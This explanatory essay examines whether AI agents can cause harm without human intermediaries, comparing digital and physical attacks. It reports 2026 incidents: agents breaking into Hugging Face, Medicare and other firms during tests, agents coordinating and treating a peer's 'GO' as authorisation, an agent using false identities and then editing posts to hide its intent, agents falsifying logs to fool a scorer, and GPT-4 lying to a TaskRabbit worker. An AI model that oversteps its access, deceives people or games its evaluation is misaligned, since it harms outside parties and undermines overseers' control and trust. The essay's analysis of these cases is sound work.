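# Can AI systems cause harm without human intermediaries? Digital and physical attacks compared

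## What counts as harm by software, and what counts as a human intermediary?

Computer programs can cause non-physical harm, which means a loss of money, data, privacy, reputation, mental health or free judgement without direct injury to a body or damage to an object. They can also cause physical harm through the machines that computers control. Ordinary software did both long before current AI, but a person now has to do less of the work. Many companies offer AI agents, programs that pursue a task on someone's behalf with little supervision. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, notes that agents that book travel, read email or make appointments have become more mainstream. This raises two questions. Can such a program do harm when no person carries out its steps? And how does harm through networks, images and conversation compare with harm by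 physical force, in its reach and in how far anyone can undo it?

Many people assume that software, because it has no body, can do little harm unless it controls a machine or a person with bad intentions uses it. Traces of this assumption appear in how people talk about AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the ways people might turn AI to harmful ends, beginning with attacks on computers. The World Economic Forum's popular account of that work, *3 ways AI could threaten our world*, began with remotely crashed cars and called physical attacks on people the biggest concern. The other half of the assumption, that a human enemy must be behind any serious attack, appears in a remark by Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Just after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the company, he said of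 the word cyberattack, "we think about nation states, we think about hacker groups" (quoted in Tuquero).

The assumption confuses how an attack reaches its victim with what it damages. An attack may travel through computers and networks or use force on bodies and objects, and either kind may cause physical or non-physical harm.

| | Non-physical effect | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital route** | A false invoice, sent by email, costs a shop its savings | Someone takes over a car's controls from afar and the car crashes |
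| **Physical route** | A thief snatches an unlocked phone and reads the owner's messages | A mugger knocks a man down |

Attacks in the upper row are digital, whatever their effects, and attacks in the lower row are physical. A digital attack that causes injury or breaks equipment is also called a cyber-physical attack.

The assumption is wrong in both cells of the upper row. Software without a body can injure people, because computers control cars, traffic lights and power grids. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the World Economic Forum that disaster would follow if someone turned every traffic signal in a city green at once, which could be done without AI. Non-physical losses can also be serious. A couple who lose their house deposit to a false invoice are worse off than a man who is shoved in the street. Physical harm can be fatal, though, and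 whether software could kill large numbers of people without human help is a separate dispute.

### What an AI agent is

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s, and that the leading companies still differ. OpenAI emphasizes the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes control, describing agents as systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes agents as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025)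 defines them more broadly, as any compound software systems that contain at least one AI model and take actions in some environment.

These wordings share enough for a working definition. An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools, such as a browser, accounts or the ability to run code, and that chooses and takes its own steps. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goal and access.

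A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to software that can run tools, and gives the model a list of those tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is text that names a tool and fills in its settings, the software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as text. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. The agent affects the world only through these tools. A bank's computer will normally move money when it receives a valid instruction from a logged-in account, whether a person typed the instruction or a model generated it.

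How much harm such a loop can do depends on its agency and its autonomy, which Feng and colleagues distinguish. Agency is roughly the capacity to carry out an intended action, and it grows with the tools the system has. Autonomy is the extent to which the designers let the system run without its user. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised all day and remain close to harmless, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user before it acts. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable agent can still have little of it. If they are right, saying "the AI acted alone" partly describes how someone chose to set it up.

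### Where people come into a harmful act

People can take part in a harmful act in at least five ways. All five could occur in a hypothetical fraud in which a criminal uses an AI agent to get a small firm to pay a false invoice.

- Someone sets the aim. The criminal gives the agent the task of getting money out of the firm.
- Someone supplies access. He provides an email account and what he knows about the firm's suppliers.
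- Someone approves steps. He reads each message before the agent sends it. At the firm, a manager may have to countersign large payments, and she is an approver too.
- Someone carries out a step. A man who lends out his bank account for a fee, a "money mule", receives the payment and passes it on.
- The victim's own act completes the harm. The firm's bookkeeper believes the invoice and makes the transfer herself, which makes this an authorised payment fraud: the deceived victim pays in person.

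The agent does the research and the writing, which used to be skilled work. Brundage and colleagues singled out this work in discussing spear phishing (deception by messages tailored to one target). They expected that automating it would let more people attempt such attacks and target many more victims.

In a variant of this fraud, the criminal has a stolen login for the firm's bank account, gives it to the agent and leaves it to make the transfer alone. This is an account takeover, in which someone gains control of another person's account and uses it as the owner would. The bookkeeper does nothing, and nobody approves the transfer. The criminal may still want a mule afterwards to turn the money into cash, but the firm has already lost it by then.

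Some harm is possible even without a criminal. Tuquero reports that in August 2026 a man told his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow, removed another person from a waiting list and moved its user up a place. The man had set the aim and supplied access, but by this account he had not asked for anyone to lose a place. This is called an undirected action, meaning a step by an AI agent that no person ordered or approved, though people set the general task. The break-in at Hugging Face was a far larger example.

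An AI system practically always needs a human intermediary to do harm if the term covers whoever sets the aim or supplies the access. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, takes this view in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. He says that people set the goals and provide the means, and that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in what its instructions left out. His firm sells security products and has an interest in customers who think about guardrails. His point is sound but limited, because knowing that a person set the goal and provided the means doesn't tell us whether anyone could have stopped the harm. That person may also be far removed from the agent that causes it. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, because agents now hand tasks to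 other agents.

Defining a human intermediary as someone who approves the action gives a different answer, because approval steps exist only where somebody builds them in. Everett Lupton, a lawyer who writes on digital technology, told Live Science that nobody can follow every action of an advanced agent that makes many decisions in a short time. He wants companies to require human approval for sensitive actions and to stop the system automatically when something unusual happens. The approver also has to know that the job is theirs. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when a human had to take over. A confused approver who clicks "yes" formally approves the step but checks very little.

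For the remaining roles, the answer depends on the case. The false invoice needs a bookkeeper to pay it, but the stolen login needs nobody. One person can therefore say that AI fraud always depends on people and another that it no longer does, and both can be right about the same transfer if they count different roles as intermediaries.

From here on, "human intermediary" means a person who carries out or approves a step between the software's decision and the harm, knowingly or not. The criminal who only sets the aim and supplies the login is the operator, not an intermediary. The countersigning manager is an intermediary, and so is the bookkeeper, even though she is also acting for the victim, because the money stays where it is until she sends it. We count her for a practical reason, which is that each intermediary is a point at which the harm can be prevented, as it is when a bookkeeper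 rings the supplier to check. Morally, though, a person who falls for a trick seems to be a target rather than a helper.

Under this reading, even a theft that a criminal planned in detail counts as harm without a human intermediary if the agent does everything after the planning. The absence of an intermediary therefore doesn't mean that no one is responsible. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer who spoke to Live Science, doubts that a company could escape responsibility simply by saying that its AI acted on its own.

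### Two earlier ways of sorting the same harms

Drawing on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, Brundage and 25 co-authors divided malicious uses of AI into three domains. Threats to digital security compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems by exposing data, altering it or making it inaccessible. Threats to physical security are physical attacks on people or infrastructure. Threats to political security damage a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely and to carry out fair policies legitimately.

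They acknowledged that the domains overlap, since hacking can end in physical injury and any kind of attack can have a political purpose. The overlap arises because the domains are sorted by both the route of an attack and the damage it does. A fake sexual image of a private person is hard to classify for a related reason. Making one need not involve breaking into a computer, and the image causes no bodily injury and does not affect public debate. Political security is the closest domain, since it includes manipulated video, but the harm to the person pictured is much more private.

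The larger gap in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is deliberate. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or organisation deploys an AI system, or compromises one, to undermine someone's security. This excludes the gym booking and every other undirected action. Their scenarios also rely heavily on people. In one, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she would open an advertisement for model trains. A freelancer builds the malicious file, she opens it, and her stolen password is put up for sale to anyone who wants to misuse the security robot she manages. The AI performs one step, and people do the rest. That was a reasonable picture in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Eight years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were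 actively using it. They also sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the "malfunctions" category at least covers harm that nobody intended. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not include the agent break-ins of summer 2026.

A second scheme classifies risks by their cause. It comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database kept mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, of which 1,480 are coded by cause. Each coded risk has one label for the entity whose decision or action causes it (human, AI or other), one for intent and one for timing, before or after the system's release. The coders attributed 42 per cent to AI systems, 38 per cent to humans and 21 per cent to "other" (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional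 causes each accounted for 35 per cent. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, includes this coding among its taxonomies.

The 42 per cent figure measures how writers on AI risk assign causes, not how often AI systems cause harm. The entries are risks as those writers described them, and some may never have happened. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity. A single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

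The label "other" makes it hard to tell whether a risk involves a human intermediary, because Slattery and colleagues use it both for risks that arise between humans and AI systems and for risks whose cause is ambiguous or unstated. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* shortens the definition to "some other reason or ambiguous", which leaves out the interaction. Slattery and colleagues concede that the choice between human and AI simplifies a reality in which many risks come from both. A coder would probably label the false invoice human and intentional, because a criminal wanted the money. The stolen login would get the same two labels, though in that case only the agent did anything after the criminal went to bed.

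## Have AI systems done harm that no person ordered?

Yes. During 2026, AI companies, two governments and a gym-goer in Australia reported that AI agents had entered or altered real computer systems without being told to. The known damage so far is modest: stolen credentials and data, repair work, and one lost place on a waiting list.

### A gym class and a research task

The gym booking is the smallest case, and it is not entirely clear-cut. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the user, Andrew, was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether his agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do, which moved Andrew only to third. His request would have disadvantaged others, but he asked whether the move was possible and didn't ask the agent to remove anyone. Australia's cyber security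 agency, ASD (2026), considers that he had not explicitly approved the removal, and adds that the agent could not reverse it.

No person approved or carried out the removal, and the stranger who lost the place took no action. Andrew found out from the agent, and ABC News then published the story. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian computer emergency response team, described the incident as believed to be the country's first known autonomous AI cyber attack.

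In an earlier incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on healthcare got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems, according to Live Science. The agent had been blocked while looking for information and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", in the words of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Someone had set the research task and given the agent its tools, but by the available accounts nobody asked for a break-in. The statistics portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems with individual claims and payments, so the damage there seems to have been small. The government learned of the incident from OpenAI almost three months later and has criticised the company for the delay.

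### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began with a test in July of how well several OpenAI models could break into software. OpenAI used a set of 898 tasks named ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a given program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

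The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they got around both limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest account of what they did next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

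As far as METR could tell from the agents' written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the flag through a shortcut, but they acted as if the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's staff set the aim, supplied the computers and ran the models with weaker safeguards than customers get. No person approved the attack or carried out any part of it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to outside infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but they seem to have been a small minority, since METR found that over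 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

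Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort alerts. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first security alert had come only on 19 July, after the attack was over. The company could have known sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of incident among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

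METR's figures warrant some caution. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could redact anything not already public. There was so much text that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But the evidence that the intruder was autonomous doesn't depend on METR or OpenAI, because the victim had described it that way before learning whose it was.

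### Tests at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation, affecting three organisations in total. The task was again to find a flag, this time on the computers of a fictional company. The model was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

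Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning in all four runs eventually stated that the company was real, and it continued anyway.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines, one of which belonged to a security company. The agent used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run its reasoning stated that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded, wrongly, that the setting was simulated.
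- An internal research model broke into one company's web application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Human error played a larger part here than at Hugging Face. Anthropic and Irregular set the aim, unknowingly supplied access, and gave the models false information. But nobody approved the break-ins or carried out any step in them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them, so without the review they might well have stayed unknown. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also breached another company's systems during a test by Irregular.

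The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately put its agents online to see what they could do under realistic conditions. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer, who helps decide which changes go in, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

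This agent needed a human intermediary, the maintainer, who stopped it by refusing. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being watchful. Its own staff had set the aim, supplied the internet access and switched off some of the models' filters. The behaviour began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within about an hour.

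AISI concedes that the set-up is part of the explanation. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This can't explain every case, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended route and still went outside it.

### An attack that people did order

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 looks similar from the victim's side, because software also did most of the work. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page attributes it to a group with reported links to the Chinese state. The group allegedly got past the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. But people chose the targets and approved the key steps, so they were both operators and human intermediaries. They could have called off the attack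 at any of those steps, whereas the Hugging Face incident had no such step.

The percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack was autonomous in the sense that matters here, because a person may still make every decision when software does nine-tenths of the work. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, make a similar distinction. They single out the Hugging Face case because no malicious person seems to have started it and nobody reportedly directed its individual steps.

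Attacks that people order may need fewer approvals in future. Anadolu reports that someone abroad used AI to attack government agencies in Taiwan in July 2026. According to the report, security researchers described the operation as "near-autonomous", with agents that changed tactics when they met obstacles. If that description is right, the attackers kept the first two roles and left most of the others to the AI, much as the criminal with the stolen bank login did.

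### How common are such events?

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous AI agents since 2022, according to an October 2026 article in ITWeb, a South African technology news site. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions, and agents that interfered with the controls for shutting them down. The same article reports a larger number from OpenAI alone, which has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. It also reports that an OpenAI agent published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work. According to Live Science, OpenAI has also said publicly that agents affected dozens of third parties. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

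It is hard to measure how often AI systems do such harm, partly because it is unclear what to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, one victim or about 700 agents. In tests the number of runs is at least known, but the results are hard to compare. Anthropic counted six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI counted 10 runs in 122, or about one in 12, a rate nearly two thousand times higher. Anthropic included only successful entry into an organisation's systems, whereas AISI included any serious step out of bounds, even if it failed. They also tested different mixtures of models on different tasks. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often an agent that books travel or tidies a spreadsheet will do something similar.

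Tests can make such behaviour look more common than it is in ordinary use. The testers told the agents to break into systems, gave some of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards that the public versions have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. AISI states that it has no clear indication that the models it tested have acted similarly outside testing.

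Other features of the record lower the count. People can report only the incidents they notice, and they often missed them. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and the Medicare break-in did not become public for three months. Andrew knew about the lost gym place only because his agent reported it. An agent's own records can also be wrong. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified some of the entries, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. All the falsified entries it found were small, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones.

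Public databases also contain little about systems that are not yet in use. Such systems account for about 2 per cent of the reports in the AI Incident Database, according to MIT, which uses a language model to sort them. Yet the biggest undirected attacks of 2026 happened during companies' internal tests, and we know about them only because the companies or their victims chose to disclose them. Even a reported incident may be hard to classify. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public reports usually leave out the agent's reasoning and browsing history, and without the user's instructions and some record of what the agent did with them, an outsider can't tell an undirected action from one the user ordered.

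There is at least one example from ordinary use besides the gym. In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the entire live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company and its customers had a 30-hour outage, according to the automatically generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). It is well established that such things happen, but nobody has a usable estimate of how often.

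### Are these just accidents?

Loris Degioanni of Sysdig holds that people always supply the goal and the access. If so, these may be ordinary accidents with a new kind of machine. Anthropic comes close to this view in its analysis of its own cases. It found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to train the model to behave well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that such an agent is essentially no different from a chess program that beats him.

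People also contributed more to the Hugging Face attack than a goal and some access, and their contribution began well before the test. Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and then sometimes give them impossible tasks. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July.

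Even if all of this is true, nobody chose the harmful step. In Russell's own comparison, no person picks the chess program's moves either. A brake failure doesn't help a car get anywhere, whereas the agents at Hugging Face broke in because, on the information they had, doing so looked useful for the task. This difference matters for preventing a repeat. Replacing the brakes fixes the car, but an agent that loses one route may find another. OpenAI had a chance to see this in early July. Its security staff blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected system, which also happened to wipe the agents' message board, but by 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

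The word "accident" fits some of these cases better than others. It fits PocketOS, where the agent seems to have misread a routine task and the deletion served no purpose. It fits some of Anthropic's runs fairly well, because a model told that everything around it is fictional has some excuse for treating a real company as part of the exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. It seems wrong for Hugging Face, where METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway. "Undirected" is a better word for these actions because it leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the agent, without excusing the operator.

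Experts also disagree about how much weight to give the incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that they illustrate an alignment problem, in which a system pursues its objective in a way its operator did not intend. He warned against treating every such event as "rogue AI", and said that the science-fiction scenario of a system that rapidly outgrows human control has not happened. He also argued that companies such as OpenAI gain from stories about how powerful their systems are, both with investors and in debates about regulation, where rules centred on the big companies could suit them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, told Anadolu that the incidents have become too numerous to dismiss as publicity. He compared the agents to the genie of folklore, which grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

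Schneier and Thickstun disagree less than they seem to, since Schneier's genie and Thickstun's alignment problem are much the same thing. Schneier has the better case on the narrower question of publicity. Hugging Face described its attacker before OpenAI came forward, AISI is a government body reporting its own embarrassment, and the Australian government had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products. Thickstun's suspicion is more useful when a company explains what an incident means, as when OpenAI calls its own a "warning shot" for the world. Schneier's remark that "it's happening everywhere" goes further than the evidence, much of which comes from tests of hacking ability.

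### Who is legally responsible?

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court has to find a person or company behind it. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits various kinds of unauthorised access to computers and requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. That is hard to prove when nobody chose the break-in. The briefing on Mondaq cites the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who consciously avoids confirming incriminating facts can count as knowing them. A prosecutor might look at what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, but the doctrine requires deliberate avoidance, so overlooking a warning would not be enough. The lawyers know of no case so far on criminal liability for an agent's autonomous hacking.

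Civil claims have progressed further. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to shoppers' Amazon accounts with their consent and shopped for them. Amazon says the browser kept doing this after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. A court granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The court's reasoning focused on the withdrawn permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. If higher courts follow that approach, a company will gain little by showing that no employee ordered a particular step. California has passed a law that generally prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

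Public authorities have started to investigate. Tuquero reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and joined 14 attorneys general from other states in asking the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued his own subpoena in September. ITWeb quotes him as saying that developers have a responsibility to make sure their models do not carry out cyber attacks, "either during model testing and development" or once in service. In Australia, the Medicare case has led to a parliamentary inquiry.

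Victims with small losses are in a weaker position than Hugging Face. The company can document its repair costs, even though its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said publicly that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The person whom Andrew's agent removed from the waiting list could in principle blame Andrew, the makers of the booking system, or Anthropic, whose model powered the agent. But the American statute allows a private claim only if the loss meets a threshold, and a missed gym class would almost certainly fall below it.

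## How does software get people to act for it?

An AI agent that cannot do something itself may be able to get a person to do it. It can pay someone, deceive someone, or send a false report to someone whose job is to respond to reports. Suppose an agent is trying to get a parcel. It could hire a courier, tell a neighbour that the parcel belongs to a friend of hers, or complain to the delivery company that the driver went to the wrong address, so that an employee fetches it. All three people would be human intermediaries, and any of them could refuse. The agent could also combine these methods, for example by lying to the courier it hires.

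### Hiring people through a website

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that must be done in person, such as collecting a package or photographing a shop. An agent can search workers' profiles, post a task, choose an applicant and arrange payment. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, workers get paid only after they supply proof, such as a photo. The agent still acts for a client, and Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site's terms make this person or company responsible for what the agent does.

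*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), examined what people and programs were using the site for. They downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February. Of the listings, 204 came from the ordinary web page. The other 99 came through connections built for software, 52 through the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services.

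Two coders then separately read every listing and judged whether it was relevant to security. They discussed the 24 listings they disagreed on, and counted a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.81 when they sorted the suspect listings into six classes of abuse.

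| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | What posters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Accounts on other companies' services, often in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Someone to pose as another person at work |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Facts about places, organisations or people |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follows and comments |
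| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time codes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Sign-ups that earn the poster a bonus |

The study's summary gives a median price of $25 per worker for these abuses, but that figure is the median for all the listings, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. The typical price was much lower in four of the six classes.

The number of abusive listings is less clear. The six classes add up to 35, but elsewhere Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abuse cases and do not explain the difference. The share is therefore between 12 and 17 per cent, which doesn't look unusual for a site where people sell odd jobs. Earlier research they cite found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, though the definitions may differ.

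Some of the suspect listings also look harmless. An automated service posted seven of the twelve in the reconnaissance class to get people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another was for a photograph of a glacier, with location data. The coders also marked a request to bring a man in Barcelona a cold drink at exactly 19:30 as security-relevant. They counted such jobs because someone could use the same method for something worse. That is a fair reason to worry about the method, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much harm was going on. In a more disturbing listing from the reconnaissance class, the poster wanted a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

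Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, mostly searches for suspicious words or numbers, and applied them to the same listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, with only one false alarm, which suggests that the site could have caught the crudest abuse with little effort. But the result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after reading these listings and had no others to test them on. They concede that a careful poster could evade the rules.

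### Was it really AI agents doing the hiring?

A programmatic post doesn't prove that an AI agent decided anything, because a person can run a simple script through the same channel. There are good signs that much of the posting was automatic, though a human fraudster who automated his advertisements would leave the same ones. The median gap between programmatic posts was 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts from the web page, and one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some posters also told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which would make sense for a program but not for a person.

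Mehta and Deshkumar say that, of those who might misuse the site, they directly observed only malicious people using it to automate abuse. They found only suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways their operators had not approved, and no case of an outsider hijacking an agent to post a job.

The share was much smaller in a later count. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The requester was labelled human in 676 and an agent or bot in 72, about 9 per cent, and those 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names. Users or the platform supply the labels, and outsiders cannot verify them. The labels were certainly unreliable in February, when the site labelled 300 of 303 listings "human", including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels.

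The figure based on the channel probably overstates autonomous hiring and the one based on the label probably understates it, but no one can say where between them the true figure lies. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from people who run or use agents. By his account, the site is mainly a place where people hire people, sometimes through software.

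### How many of these jobs get done?

The site claimed that 10,000 people had signed up within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. It claimed almost 392,000 users by 11 February, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026), and more than 776,000 by the time of JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). These are the site's own figures, and creating a profile is free. Teletica also reports that in February only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to be paid.

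Many of the 303 listings were for more than one worker, and together they offered 12,049 places. Only about 295 of these, or 2.4 per cent, appear to have been filled. (The study gives the share as 97.4 per cent because it divides the filled places by the number of listings, and one of its tables gives 0.8 per cent.) Nine listings, mostly social media campaigns, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the filled places. Most places went unfilled even though workers had sent in at least 30,000 applications.

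In Y Combinator's company profile *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. If both figures are right, the site took in four cents per user per month.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to find work on RentAHuman in its first weeks. His article, Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), reports that he earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent approached him, although he asked for only $5 an hour. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He later took a taxi to collect some flyers, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was on the way and then told him the flyers weren't ready.

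Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters never intend to pay. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. They also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places, and they conclude that posters are systematically taking work for free. One unpaid application is weak evidence for that, and a new site with many idle posters could produce the same numbers.

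People do complete some of the jobs. Pérez Colomé reports that in October someone in Budapest held up a sign for two hours for $70. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was an artist who wanted to try out the site.

### Deceiving a hired worker

The best-known case of a model lying to a worker comes from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023, when GPT-4 was its newest model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told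 the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

This result is less impressive than retellings suggest. GPT-4 could not use a web browser during the test, so a researcher carried out its steps and gave it hints. In the same set of tests, an early version of the model was ineffective at gathering resources or copying itself without help. The exchange did show that a model could produce a plausible lie when a person became suspicious, but one exchange is not enough to estimate how often such a lie would work.

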